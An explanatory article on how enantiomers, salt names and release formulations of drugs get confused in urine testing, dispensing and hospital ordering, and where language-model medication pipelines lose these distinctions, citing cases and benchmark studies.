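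A routine urine test can also fail to distinguish the two enantiomers of methamphetamine. Laboratories first screen the sample with an immunoassay, a quick antibody-based test that responds more strongly to the d-enantiomer but can't identify which one is present. They then analyze positive samples by gas chromatography and mass spectrometry, which separate compounds and identify them by mass. Enantiomers have the same mass and pass through an ordinary column together, so the routine version of this analysis shows only that methamphetamine is present.

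Most laboratories separate a drug's two mirror-image forms by attaching another handed molecule to them. The resulting compounds are no longer mirror images of each other, so an ordinary column can separate them. In US federal workplace testing, a doctor called a medical review officer can order this extra test if someone with a positive result says they used an inhaler.

For *Methamphetamine and Amphetamine Isomer Concentrations in Human Urine Following Controlled Vicks VapoInhaler* (2014), Smith, Nichols and colleagues had 22 healthy adults use the inhaler at the recommended dose, up to 28 inhalations over two days. They found no d-methamphetamine in any of 391 urine samples, but 25 samples, from two of the participants, had at least 250 micrograms of l-methamphetamine per litre, the federal cutoff for a confirmed positive. Those samples would test positive for methamphetamine if the test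 didn't separate the enantiomers.

Most inhaler users wouldn't reach that stage, because a sample has to fail the immunoassay first. Of the three immunoassays that Smith and colleagues tried, one gave nine false positives, another gave one and the third gave none. The first assay reacted to lower concentrations of l-methamphetamine than its specifications implied. Its manufacturer reported that l-methamphetamine produced 38 percent of the d-enantiomer's response, so a sample should need about 1,300 micrograms per litre of it to reach the assay's cutoff of 500. Two of the false positives contained only 534 and 587 micrograms per litre.

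The risk from using an inhaler as directed therefore looks small, but the consequences for an individual can be serious. Smith and colleagues cite a 1977 case report about a patient who was accused of illicit drug use until an enantiomer test supported his account that he had used a Vicks inhaler. Heavier use also raises the levels. In an older experiment, three people inhaled every 20 minutes for six hours, and their levels peaked at 1,520, 1,950 and 6,000 micrograms per litre.

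Even the enantiomer test needs interpretation. Under the 2010 federal manual, a review officer reported the result as negative if more than 80 percent of the methamphetamine was the l-enantiomer, and as positive if more than 20 percent was the d-enantiomer. These percentages came from a 1991 advisory based on what laboratories could measure in the 1980s. The 20 percent allowance was partly for impure reagents. If the chiral reagent that a laboratory attaches to the methamphetamine contains a little of its own mirror image, some l-methamphetamine shows up as the d-enantiomer.

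The National Laboratory Certification Program measured this effect with six inhalers from local pharmacies. A laboratory using the common reagent reported 2 to 2.5 percent d-methamphetamine in them, while one using a purer reagent reported none. That error is far below the old threshold of 20 percent, which left a wide margin in favour of the person tested. A sample with 5,000 micrograms of methamphetamine per litre, 15 percent of it d-methamphetamine, would contain 750 micrograms per litre of the d-enantiomer, three times the cutoff, and still count as negative. After the government halved the cutoff in 2010, review officers reported more positives with less than 20 percent of the d-enantiomer, some with total methamphetamine above 5,000 micrograms per litre.

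A language model that learned the 80/20 rule from older documents shouldn't present it as current without checking. The Department of Health and Human Services' *MRO Guidance Manual* (2024) is newer than those documents, and it doesn't apply to the separate testing programme for transport workers.

A result of pure l-methamphetamine doesn't prove that somebody used an inhaler, because the body also produces it from selegiline, a prescription drug for Parkinson's disease. If a model summarises a medical record that says only "methamphetamine: positive", it should keep that wording and add that the report doesn't identify the enantiomer. Writing "uses illegal methamphetamine" would be a false merge. "Probably a nasal inhaler" would also be a guess, since 20 of the 22 people in the inhaler study never reached the confirmation cutoff.

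## Formulations: the same drug released or carried differently

Two tablets can contain the same amount of the same salt of the same enantiomer and still need different instructions, because one releases its drug within an hour and the other over a day. An injected dose that is safe when tiny fat particles carry the drug may be fatal in a version without them.

### How release speed changes the blood level

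The *one-compartment model* treats the body as a single container of volume V in which the drug mixes evenly. The drug enters the blood at a rate proportional to the amount not yet absorbed, with absorption constant ka, and leaves at a rate proportional to the amount in the body, with elimination constant ke. If a fraction F of the dose D reaches the blood, the concentration after time t is:

**C(t) = F × D × ka / (V × (ka − ke)) × (e^(−ke × t) − e^(−ka × t))**

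With an extended-release tablet, ka mostly reflects how fast the tablet lets the drug out, since the gut can't absorb it any sooner.

In this example, an invented drug has a dose of 100 mg, a volume of distribution of 100 L and a half-life of 4 hours, and the whole dose reaches the blood. Its elimination rate constant, ke, is ln 2 / 4, or 0.173 per hour. An absorption rate constant of 2 per hour is typical of an ordinary tablet, and 0.1 per hour is typical of a slow-release one.

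| After one 100 mg dose | ka = 2 per hour | ka = 0.1 per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time of peak | 1.3 hours | 7.5 hours |
| Peak level | 0.79 mg/L | 0.27 mg/L |
| Level after 12 hours | 0.14 mg/L | 0.24 mg/L |
| Level after 24 hours | 0.02 mg/L | 0.10 mg/L |
| Total exposure | 5.8 mg·h/L | 5.8 mg·h/L |

Concentration peaks at time (ln ka − ln ke) / (ka − ke). Total exposure, the area under the concentration-time curve, is F × D / (V × ke). This doesn't depend on ka, so the two tablets deliver the same exposure even though one peak is almost three times as high as the other.

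Some extended-release products release their drug at a constant rate instead. *Application of Pharmacokinetic-Pharmacodynamic Modeling in Drug Delivery* gives the equation for this, in which the drug level rises towards a plateau equal to the release rate divided by the clearance (V × ke). If the invented tablet released 5 mg an hour for 20 hours, the level would reach 0.28 mg/L, close to the slow tablet's peak in the table.

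Slow release also makes the drug's half-life look longer than it is. The body still removes the drug with a half-life of 4 hours, but late in the day the blood level from the slow tablet falls with a half-life of 6.9 hours (ln 2 / 0.1) because the gut is still absorbing the drug. Pharmacologists call this *flip-flop kinetics*, and *Flip-Flop Pharmacokinetics in Pregnancy and the Future of Obstetric Pharmacology* explains that the slower of the two constants sets the final slope. Blood levels after swallowed doses may not be enough to tell which constant is which, because swapping ka and ke in the equation changes the curve's height but not its shape.

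A half-life copied from data on an extended-release tablet may reflect how slowly the tablet releases the drug rather than how quickly the body eliminates it. One remedy is to compare formulations. *Pharmacokinetics, Pharmacodynamics, Efficacy and Drug Resistance Selection of Injectable Long‐Acting Lenacapavir* models an HIV drug that comes as tablets and as a slowly absorbed injection. It takes the elimination constant from the tablet data, then fits absorption separately for each injected formulation.

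### Crushing a tablet or taking it twice

Crushing an extended-release tablet can destroy the structure that slows the drug's release. If crushing raised ka from 0.1 to 2 per hour, the patient would reach the 0.79 mg/L peak little more than an hour after the dose, and by the next morning the level would be a sixth of the level from an intact tablet. Patients can still halve a Toprol-XL tablet along its score line, because each pellet inside controls its own release, but they shouldn't chew or crush it.

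The other common mistake is to take a once-daily tablet twice a day, as one would the ordinary version. Its effect is clearest after several days, once the levels repeat from one day to the next. These figures come from the same equation, with the remains of earlier doses added in:

| Repeated dosing | Highest level | Lowest level | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow tablet, 100 mg once a day | 0.33 mg/L | 0.11 mg/L | 0.24 mg/L |
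| Slow tablet, 100 mg twice a day | 0.53 mg/L | 0.39 mg/L | 0.48 mg/L |
| Ordinary tablet, 50 mg twice a day | 0.46 mg/L | 0.08 mg/L | 0.24 mg/L |
| Ordinary or fully crushed tablet, 100 mg once a day | 0.81 mg/L | 0.02 mg/L | 0.24 mg/L |

If a patient takes the slow tablet twice a day, their lowest drug level is higher than the highest level on the correct schedule. Taking two slow tablets together once a day would double all three figures in the first row. Crushing the tablet does not change the average level, but it produces a spike followed by many hours with very little drug. A check on total daily milligrams would detect the doubled dose but not the crushed tablet.

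The model holds F fixed, but crushing may also change F in real patients. In *Comparative Analysis of Verapamil Pharmacokinetics* (2024), Kumagai, Sambe and colleagues gave six healthy men a 40 mg tablet of the heart drug verapamil, first whole, then suspended in warm water and finally crushed. Exposure over 24 hours was 1.7 times as high with the crushed tablet as with the whole one, and 1.3 times as high with the suspension. These were ordinary tablets, so the result doesn't show how crushing affects extended-release ones. The exact ratios are also uncertain because there were only six men, who all took the versions in the same order. Still, the study shows that the same dose of the same product can produce different exposure depending on how the tablet is handled.

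People who can't swallow often receive crushed medicines through a tube into the stomach. *Medication delivery errors in outpatients with percutaneous endoscopic gastrostomy* examined 1,049 prescriptions for such patients at home and found 213 errors, affecting 59 percent of patients. Of these errors, 99 percent involved medicines that should not be crushed or otherwise altered, and 96 percent of the medicines involved had a liquid or dispersible substitute. If a carer asks a chatbot whether "metoprolol" can go down the tube, the answer depends on which formulation the patient has.

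### Metoprolol: a salt name that stands in for a release form

In the United States, metoprolol succinate is by convention the slow-release form and metoprolol tartrate the immediate-release form. In Canada, manufacturers also sell slow-release tablets of the tartrate. A language model that had learned "tartrate means immediate-release" as a chemical fact would misread the medication list of a Canadian patient taking those tablets.

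Other drugs, such as the antidepressant bupropion, have no such convention. Bupropion comes as immediate-release tablets and two kinds of slow-release tablet, all containing the hydrochloride, so the salt name doesn't distinguish them. Software that strips salt names from drug records would lose no information about release for bupropion, but it could delete the only word in an American metoprolol record that shows which tablet the patient takes.

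Amato and Schiff write that when a hospital has to replace extended-release metoprolol with the immediate-release tartrate, the daily dose should typically be split into two to four smaller doses. The man who died after receiving 300 mg of the tartrate at once would then have received 75 to 150 mg at a time.

He had reportedly not taken his beta blocker for 36 hours before admission, so an earlier dose would have added little to the new one. That night he developed atrioventricular block, in which electrical signals don't pass normally from the upper to the lower chambers of the heart. Amato and Schiff list this among the effects of an excessive single dose of metoprolol, along with a slow heartbeat, low blood pressure and heart failure.

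Hospital software makes it easy to order the wrong formulation. Amato and Schiff cite two studies of electronic ordering errors in which choosing the wrong formulation of an oral drug was among the most common types. They recommend software that uses the illness, dose and frequency to block such orders. For metoprolol, "300 mg once daily" is a strong sign that the prescriber means the extended-release tablet, even when the order lists the wrong salt.

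### Why suffixes are unreliable

Most extended-release products have a suffix on the brand name, which should be clearer than a salt name. Stewart (2019), in *Focus on Error Prevention (Fall 2019)*, describes a dispensing error in Ontario involving one such suffix. A 61-year-old man brought his pharmacy a prescription for two diabetes medicines, Diamicron MR and Janumet XR. The pharmacy dispensed the Diamicron correctly but supplied plain Janumet instead of Janumet XR. Both versions of Janumet come in the prescribed strength, 50 mg of sitagliptin with 1,000 mg of metformin.

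The man followed the instructions and took two tablets at bedtime, which would have been a normal schedule for Janumet XR, usually taken once a day. But he had plain Janumet, usually taken twice a day, so he got 2,000 mg of immediate-release metformin at once. This continued for three months, until he brought in a new prescription and the pharmacy dispensed the right product. The pharmacist at first assumed the doctor had changed the medicine, and found the error only by looking up the earlier prescription. Stewart doesn't report any harm.

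The doctor had written "XR" between the names of the two drugs, where it was easy to miss. Stewart adds that the pharmacist didn't notice the mismatch between plain Janumet and a once-daily instruction. Stewart also questions the same prescription's twice-daily schedule for Diamicron MR, because it could make the patient's blood sugar fall too low at night.

Suffixes can mislead even readers who notice them. Two manufacturers may use different suffixes for identical formulations, or similar suffixes for different ones, according to Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Drug Name Suffix Confusion is a Common Source of Errors* (2004). Products containing the heart drug diltiazem carried the suffixes SR, CD, XR, XT and LA. Suffixes can also differ between countries. The American advisory lists an antibiotic as Cipro XR, while Stewart's Canadian list has Cipro XL.

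Two slow-release products of the same drug may not be interchangeable either. Wellbutrin SR is a twice-daily form of bupropion and Wellbutrin XL is a once-daily form, and both come as 150 mg tablets. A program that translated both SR and XL into "extended-release" would merge them. Using the full words, as the advisory suggests for spoken orders, protects against mistaking a slow-release tablet for a fast one but doesn't distinguish SR from XL. American generic versions of both now have "extended-release tablets" in their names, with SR or XL added in brackets.

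Many brand-name suffixes have nothing to do with release, so a rule that treated every suffix as a release form would misread them. Vicodin ES was a stronger version of the painkiller Vicodin, Tri-Cyclen Lo is a contraceptive with less oestrogen than Tri-Cyclen, and the P in Alphagan P, an eye drop, refers to its preservative.

Prescribers sometimes write a suffix that no product has. The Pennsylvania advisory describes a physician assistant who wrote "Vicodin RS", meaning "regular strength". The pharmacist and a technician both read it as Vicodin ES, which contained 7.5 mg of the opioid instead of 5 mg, before a phone call clarified the order. The advisory also lists reports that mention "Lopressor XL", which was never sold. The writer presumably meant Toprol-XL. A language model trained on such reports may treat "Lopressor XL" as a real drug.

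Pharmacists have also dispensed Metadate ER for Metadate CD, two slow-release forms of the stimulant methylphenidate, because they didn't know the CD product existed. A model could make a similar mistake if its training data contained few mentions of the rarer product, replacing that product's suffix with the more common one.

### Tacrolimus: prescribing by brand

Transplant patients take tacrolimus to stop their immune system from attacking the new organ. Too little can lead to rejection, and too much is toxic and raises the risk of infection. The range between the two is narrow, so doctors adjust the dose based on the drug's measured level in the blood.

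Prograf is an immediate-release capsule taken twice a day, and Advagraf is a prolonged-release capsule taken once a day. Both come in strengths of 0.5, 1 and 5 mg, according to ISMP Canada's *Anti-Rejection Medications* (2022). Envarsus PA, another once-daily product, also comes in a 1 mg strength, so "tacrolimus 1 mg" could be any of the three. Patients need fewer milligrams of Envarsus because more of each dose reaches the blood. In the equation, both ka and F for Envarsus differ from those for the immediate-release capsule.

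Suppose a patient is stable on 4 mg of Advagraf once a day and the pharmacy supplies Prograf instead. The result depends on what happens to the instructions:

- If the patient goes on taking 4 mg once a day, the daily total is right, but the peak is higher and the level before the next dose may be too low.
- If the label now says 4 mg twice a day, because Prograf is a twice-daily drug, the patient takes double the intended amount.

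In the opposite mix-up, a patient prescribed 2 mg of Prograf twice a day receives Advagraf instead and takes 2 mg once a day, which is half the intended daily dose.

ISMP Canada screened 2,446 reports from August 2016 to July 2021 and kept 179 that clearly involved anti-rejection medicines. Tacrolimus was the most frequently reported drug, at 44.7 percent, and most formulation mix-ups were between its immediate-release and extended-release products. In one case, a pharmacy dispensed an extended-release product instead of an immediate-release one. A routine test showed a tacrolimus level far above the intended range, and the patient had developed a chronic infection by the time anyone discovered the error. Reporting is voluntary, so these numbers don't measure how often mix-ups happen.

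The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medicines regulator, had been receiving reports of unintended switches between oral tacrolimus products since 2008. A few led to toxicity or transplant rejection, according to MHRA's *Oral tacrolimus products* (2012). MHRA advised doctors to prescribe oral tacrolimus, and pharmacists to dispense it, by brand name only. If a prescription doesn't clearly state the brand, the pharmacist should contact the prescriber. A deliberate change of brand requires specialist supervision and careful monitoring. MHRA reissued the advice in November 2017 after more products came on the market, and the UK's dictionary of medicines has a flag for drugs that should be prescribed by brand.

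The rule is stricter than a distinction between fast and slow release. MHRA's notice lists 11 brands of immediate-release capsule and covers switches among them as well as switches to Advagraf. An entry such as "tacrolimus 1 mg immediate-release capsule" would therefore still be a false merge in a British prescribing system. ISMP Canada recommends a slightly different practice, writing both the brand and generic names at every stage. That seems safer where a reader may not know the brands, since the names "Adoport" and "Advagraf" don't show that the first is taken twice daily and the second once daily.

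### Amphotericin B: the same vial size, a different safe dose

Amphotericin B treats severe fungal infections. It probably works by binding to sterols, fat-like molecules in fungal cell membranes. Human cell membranes also contain sterols, which may explain some of the drug's toxicity. The drug doesn't dissolve in water, so every injectable product needs an ingredient to disperse it. Fungizone, the oldest of these products, uses the bile salt deoxycholate. Liposomal products enclose the drug in liposomes, which are tiny spheres of fat, and lipid-complex products bind it to fats in a different arrangement.

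An infusion into a vein has no absorption step, so ka plays no part here. What differs is where the carrier takes the drug and how quickly it lets go of it. Fungizone is much more toxic to the kidneys than the liposomal products, according to the Specialist Pharmacy Service, a National Health Service (NHS) body that advises on medicines. The safe doses differ accordingly:

| | Liposomal amphotericin B | Fungizone |
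| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual adult dose per day | 1 to 10 mg/kg | Up to 1 mg/kg |
| Absolute daily limit | Depends on the product | 1.5 mg/kg |
| Example for an 80 kg adult | 400 mg (at 5 mg/kg) | 120 mg (at the limit) |
| Number of 50 mg vials | 8 | 2.4 |

Eight vials of Fungizone would be 3.3 times the limit and 20 times the recommended first daily dose of 0.25 mg/kg, which doctors then raise gradually. emc's *Fungizone 50mg Powder for Sterile Concentrate*, the UK product information, warns that an overdose can stop the heart and that dialysis can't remove the drug. It gives an infusion time of two to six hours and links infusions of less than one hour to disturbed heart rhythm. Someone who gives Fungizone using the instructions for a liposomal product, which is infused faster, may therefore get both the dose and the speed wrong.

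The opposite error, giving the liposomal product at a Fungizone dose, is less dramatic but still harmful because it may fail to control the infection. You can't always tell from the milligrams per kilogram which product the doctor meant. Although an order for 5 mg/kg can't be for Fungizone, an order for 1 mg/kg could be for either product.

British hospitals have known about the danger since 2007. That year two cancer patients died at Heartlands Hospital in Birmingham after each reportedly received five times the correct dose, according to The Pharma Letter's *UK patients given "five times" cancer drug dose* (2007). A common dose of liposomal amphotericin, 5 mg/kg, is five times the usual upper dose of Fungizone, 1 mg/kg. After the deaths, the National Patient Safety Agency alerted health staff. It had counted 53 incidents with injectable amphotericin between January 2004 and July 2007, according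 to Hospital Pharmacy Europe's *NPSA issues fungal drug warning*.

The Aspergillus Website's *Deaths caused by Tragic Error in Dosage of an Antifungal* describes a case in which a new doctor didn't know the ward's convention for the drug, and senior nurses neither noticed the dosing error nor explained the convention. The doctor also hadn't read the notes supplied with the drug, which stated the maximum safe dose. A convention that only regular staff know can work for years and then fail when someone new arrives. Like the new doctor, a language model reading the ward's notes wouldn't know the convention.

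The MHRA issued its own warning in *Parenteral amphotericin B* (2010), and cautionary statements were added to Fungizone's packaging. In July 2018, after learning of a third fatal case, the agency published a reminder, also titled *Parenteral amphotericin B*, in which it asked staff to use the full generic name with the brand name and to check the product whenever a dose exceeded 1.5 mg/kg.

#### The 2020 name change

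Two years later, in *Liposomal and lipid-complex formulations* (July 2020), MHRA added "liposomal", "pegylated-liposomal" or "lipid-complex" to the names of medicines with a high risk of mix-ups. AmBisome became AmBisome Liposomal and Abelcet became Abelcet LipidComplex, while Fungizone's name stayed the same.

The change also covers cancer drugs, including doxorubicin, which comes in three injectable forms. Caelyx became Caelyx pegylated-liposomal (its liposomes have a polymer coating that keeps them in the blood longer), and Myocet became Myocet liposomal. Ordinary doxorubicin has no added word. A European review of worldwide data had found five reported mix-ups between liposomal and ordinary doxorubicin, one of them fatal. Five reports are too few to estimate a rate, but longer names may be justified for cancer drugs even if mix-ups are rare.

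Software that searches the new names for "liposomal" also finds "pegylated-liposomal", a different product with a different dose. And because the ordinary forms have no qualifier, "doxorubicin" alone may mean the ordinary form or that somebody left the qualifier out.

#### A death after the name change

Ray McMahon, a 68-year-old professor of pathology, died in February 2025 at Wythenshawe Hospital in Manchester. An infectious disease consultant had recommended liposomal amphotericin if his chest infection didn't improve. According to *“Cascade of errors” led to death of histopathologist* (2025) by JMW Solicitors, who represented his family, the prescription was for a liposomal preparation that had to be refrigerated, but the one he needed was stored at room temperature. The pharmacy therefore looked in the wrong place and mistook Fungizone, which is kept in a refrigerator, for the prescribed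 drug.

His heart stopped nearly an hour into the infusion, when it was almost complete. The hospital discovered the error the next day. AusDoc's *Leading pathologist died after fatal medication error at his own hospital* reports that he received three times the recommended dose. That is close to the ratio of 5 mg/kg to Fungizone's limit. BBC's *Pathologist died after hospital gave him wrong drug* reports that in November 2025 the coroner concluded that he had died from an overdose of the wrong medication and that neglect had contributed. The MHRA had counted three such deaths in the UK by 2020, so there have been at least four.

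The doctors in this case specified "liposomal" in both the recommendation and the prescription, but the pharmacy still supplied Fungizone. A clear name helps only if the person taking the drug from the refrigerator knows that a second, much more toxic product exists. The Specialist Pharmacy Service warns that front-line staff may never have heard of Fungizone because hospitals use it so rarely. *The Problem with Amphotericin* (2020) had already pointed out that safe use depends on staff knowledge and awareness.

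The official advice on names has also become dated, because since 2018 several new liposomal products have come on the market and Abelcet has left it. The Specialist Pharmacy Service considers all the liposomal products interchangeable. Their names now include the licence holder's name, which may distract from the word "liposomal", so the service suggests that hospitals consider leaving out the company name. It also advises against calling a product "conventional" or "originator", because some reference works use those words for the first product of either type. Yet the MHRA's 2020 notice calls Fungizone "conventional amphotericin", so a model may have learned "conventional" in both senses.

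British doctors must name the brand of tacrolimus even when two capsules release the drug at the same speed. For liposomal amphotericin, however, separating the brands would usually be a false split, and it could draw attention away from the word "liposomal", which prevents an overdose. The service lets each organisation decide whether to follow the 2018 advice.

In December 2025 MHRA added a note to its 2018 reminder, acknowledging that some of the names in the reminder are out of date and announcing a review. By the end of April 2026 it had added no outcome to that page. In July 2026 the Specialist Pharmacy Service was still discussing with MHRA and NHS England whether the names of amphotericin injections could change again.

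## Where a language model loses the form

Suppose a doctor orders "metoprolol succinate ER 50 mg", and the patient later asks a chatbot connected to the medical record how to take it. The order includes both the salt and the release form, so the system has enough information to identify the tablet. NDCList's *Metoprolol succinate 50 mg 24HR Extended Release Oral Tablet* gives the matching RxNorm entry, number 866436. A typical system handles the order in five steps and can lose the salt or the release form at any of them.

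| Step | What can go wrong | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | The system records "metoprolol" without "succinate" or "ER" | Mostly inference |
| Normalization | The order becomes the ingredient "metoprolol" | Documented, and often deliberate |
| Retrieval | A search returns a passage about the tartrate tablet | Inference from tests on other near-identical passages |
| Reasoning | The model applies facts about one product to another | Documented for skin and oral products, inference for metoprolol |
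| Writing | The answer says "metoprolol 50 mg" | Inference |

Few researchers have followed a drug name through a whole system. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* reviews 94 studies of software that compiles a list of a patient's medicines and checks it for discrepancies. Of these, 92 extracted medication information from text or images, and only two looked for discrepancies. The evidence for each step therefore comes from separate studies.

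### Reading the order

A typed order reaches the model intact unless other software cleans it up first. A handwritten order needs a vision-language model to turn the image into text. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics. For each medicine, the model fills in several fields, including the name as written, the active ingredient and the dosage form.

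When grading the ingredient, the benchmark can accept a different salt, ester or hydrate with the same active moiety, or a broader parent name. A model that wrote "metoprolol" where the answer key had "metoprolol succinate" could get full credit. That is reasonable for these prescriptions, which usually give only a brand name, so the model has to infer the ingredient. But a high ingredient score doesn't show that a model keeps the salt. The benchmark also grades the name as written, so a model would lose marks for leaving out "ER".

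### Normalization that removes the salt on purpose

The clearest evidence of lost qualifiers comes from normalization, where some systems drop the form by design. *RxMap* (Korpela, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool that maps messy medication names to RxNorm ingredients. Researchers need this mapping to count drugs in surveys with entries such as "ACETAM CODEINE #3".

RxMap works as follows:

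1. It removes any text in parentheses and converts the rest to capitals.
2. A conventional algorithm finds the RxNorm entry whose words best match the string, then follows RxNorm's links from that entry to the generic ingredient.
3. A language model reads the string and lists the active ingredients.
4. RxMap compares the two results. If they agree, it labels the match "high confidence".
5. If they differ, RxMap converts both to RxNorm's ingredient names and compares them again. "Codeine phosphate" and "codeine" then agree, and the match gets "moderate confidence".
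6. If they still differ, RxMap splits the language model's list into smaller groups and looks for a valid entry for each. These matches get "low confidence".

For the metoprolol order, the algorithm in step 2 might find the exact tablet and then discard its salt, release form and strength, leaving only "metoprolol". The language model would probably list metoprolol too, so the match would get "high confidence". An order for "metoprolol tartrate 50 mg" would end up with the same ingredient and probably the same label. The confidence label applies only to the ingredient, not the form.

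Korpela and colleagues tested RxMap on 22,624 different strings from a US health survey and 1,363 from HIV research. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of returned entries that are correct) and recall (the share of correct entries that the system finds).

| Method | F1, survey strings | F1, HIV research strings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RxMap's matching algorithm alone | 0.859 | 0.896 |
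| RxMap with GPT-5 nano | 0.906 | 0.919 |
| RxMap with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.966 | 0.956 |

On the survey strings, the Gemini version raised precision from 0.865 to 0.969 and recall from 0.853 to 0.964. The gain came largely from misspelled, shortened and brand names, which the matching algorithm often failed to recognise.

These scores don't measure whether RxMap keeps the salt. In the answer key, the correct result for "MORPHINE HYDROCHLORIDE" is morphine, so dropping the hydrochloride counts as a success. The key keeps some salts, such as potassium chloride and ferrous fumarate, because RxNorm treats them as ingredients, so a program can't assume that ingredient-level names never include a salt.

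The key also seems to wrongly merge norgestrel with levonorgestrel. It maps the contraceptive Lo/Ovral to ethinyl estradiol and levonorgestrel, but Lo/Ovral contains norgestrel, a racemate whose active enantiomer is levonorgestrel. A system that correctly answered "norgestrel" would therefore lose marks. A tablet with 0.3 mg of norgestrel contains 0.15 mg of levonorgestrel, so anyone who combined the key's ingredient with the label's strength would double the levonorgestrel dose.

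Most of RxMap's errors arose in the low-confidence matches. Korpela and colleagues describe three common patterns:

- RxMap chose a general name over a specific variant, such as vitamin D instead of cholecalciferol.
- It mapped herbal supplements to an active compound instead of the plant.
- It chose the wrong salt for some branded products.

They attribute these errors to the language model's ability to generalise, which helps it with misspellings but can also make it miss fine chemical distinctions. They don't report how many errors fit each pattern, so the share that involve salts is unknown.

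RxMap's cleaning step removes text in parentheses and converts everything to capitals. This matters little when counting ingredients, but a developer who reused the code for prescriptions could lose the form before the order reached the language model. The first change would delete the "SR" or "XL" from American generic names for bupropion, and the second would merge the prefixes *d-* and D-.

#### Codes from memory and codes from a lookup

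Some systems ask the language model for a terminology code directly. *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization* (2025) tested this with 48 medication terms. The system succeeded on all 48 when it had a tool for searching the terminology and failed on all 48 without it. About 10 percent of the codes it produced from memory didn't exist, and the rest were real codes for other names.

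Newer models have the same weakness. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SNOMED CT, an international clinical terminology. Without a lookup, 18 to 54 percent of their codes were invalid. Software can reject most of these because the last digit of a SNOMED code is a checksum, and it is usually wrong in invented codes. The checksum can't catch a valid code for the tartrate tablet when a different salt was meant.

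A lookup helps only if the system then picks the right form from the results. Kimura, Kawakami and colleagues, in *Mapping Drug Terms via Integration of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Algorithm*, combined a search with a language model to map Japanese drug names to RxNorm. A developer can instruct the model in such a system to accept only the exact salt in the query or to accept any salt, and that choice would determine whether the order for metoprolol succinate keeps its salt. Terminologies can also disagree about the form. According to SNOMED International's *RXNorm*, RxNorm uses a hydrate for the liver drug odevixibat, while SNOMED uses the name without the water.

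Formulations also cause trouble in clinic notes. *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (2026) lists "combination or formulation mismatch" as one category of names that its rule-based software failed to normalize.

### Retrieval among passages that look alike

Many chatbots search a collection of documents and give the language model the best matches. The search often uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Passages about the two metoprolol tablets share most of their words and much of their meaning, so their embeddings are probably similar.

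*FormBench* (Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch, 2026) tests searches among similar passages from patents on medicines, paints, cosmetics and other mixtures. Each query has one correct passage among about a million. A search scores 1 if it ranks that passage first, 0.63 if second, 0.29 if tenth and 0 if below tenth.

| Search method | Random other passages | Similar other passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
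| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 0.213 | 0.009 |
| Word matching (BM25) | 0.467 | 0.375 |
| Qwen3 embeddings trained on this task | 0.484 | 0.409 |

The OpenAI model averaged 0.009, so it ranked the correct passage in the top ten for at most about 3 percent of queries. The Qwen3 embeddings scored 0.232 among similar passages before the extra training, so the problem isn't inherent in embeddings.

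The test probably overstates how well word matching works, because a language model wrote each query from the passage it was meant to find. It also excludes questions purely about chemical names, and its similar passages differ in what the ingredients do rather than in their salts. Venugopal and colleagues therefore show that general embeddings can miss small technical differences, but they do not measure how often these embeddings confuse succinate with tartrate.

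*CliniQ* (2025), a benchmark built on health records, also found that word matching worked well and embeddings worked poorly when searching many patients' records for a drug. Most of its drug queries are a single word with no salt or release form, so they don't test whether a search loses that detail. Word matching would find "succinate" but could miss a passage that says "extended-release" or "XL" when the query says "ER".

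A language model can extract the wrong dose even from the right document. *Integrating Medication Leaflets Utilizing FHIR and an LLM-Based Question-Answer Pipeline* describes leaflets that cover several variants of a product but don't clearly link each dosage instruction to one of them. A model that extracts a single dose from such a leaflet may give the dose for a different variant.

### Reasoning from a name or a structure

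A model can still confuse products even when it receives the full name. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) examined a system that reviewed the medicines of real patients in Britain. The system repeatedly falsely merged two formulations, judging the risks of medicines applied to the skin as if the patient had swallowed them, although much less of the drug reaches the blood through the skin. In three cases it also misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of isosorbide mononitrate for angina, variously implying that it contained an anti-clotting drug, a calcium channel blocker or an opioid. Factual errors of all kinds made up 14 percent of the system's failures.

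Training text probably makes such confusion more likely. Everyday text often omits the salt name, so "metoprolol" appears beside both the once-daily and the twice-daily schedule. A model trained on this text may then associate both schedules with the parent name and only weakly connect "succinate" to either. Researchers could test this inference by training one copy of a model on the original text and another on the same text with the salt names restored.

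#### What ChemIDBench found

Research suggests that the facts a model can recall about a drug depend on which name it receives. In *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*, Saadi and Wang (2026) built a benchmark, ChemIDBench, from 896 approved drugs. They asked seven open models, with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, the same questions about each drug using its common name, its systematic chemical name and its SMILES string.

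When asked what condition a drug treats, the models were right for 22.5 to 43.5 percent of drugs when given the common name, but for only 0.9 to 3.7 percent when given SMILES. They did better with SMILES when asked whether the molecule contains a benzene ring, which can be read from the structure. They were right 80 to 95 percent of the time with SMILES and 58 to 77 percent with the name.

Failure to recognise the molecule explains only some of the models' errors. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B correctly named 62 drugs from their SMILES, but it gave the right use for these drugs 40.3 percent of the time when asked by name and 3.2 percent when asked by SMILES. Adding the name to the SMILES closed more than 90 percent of the gap in all six models for which Saadi and Wang report this test, so the models contained the information but didn't retrieve it from the SMILES alone.

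Saadi and Wang also paired the SMILES of one drug with the name of another. When asked to identify the molecule, the models mostly repeated the wrong name, though their answers about benzene rings still followed the structure. The models rejected only 17.5 to 43.1 percent of wrong names that belonged to similar molecules when asked whether a name matched a structure.

Even the 43.1 percent overstates that model's ability to tell wrong names from correct ones, because it also rejected 34.5 percent of the correct names. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B discriminated best, rejecting 36.9 percent of the similar wrong names and 6.4 percent of the correct ones. A system that uses one of these models to check whether a name matches a structure would therefore miss most mismatches between similar drugs.

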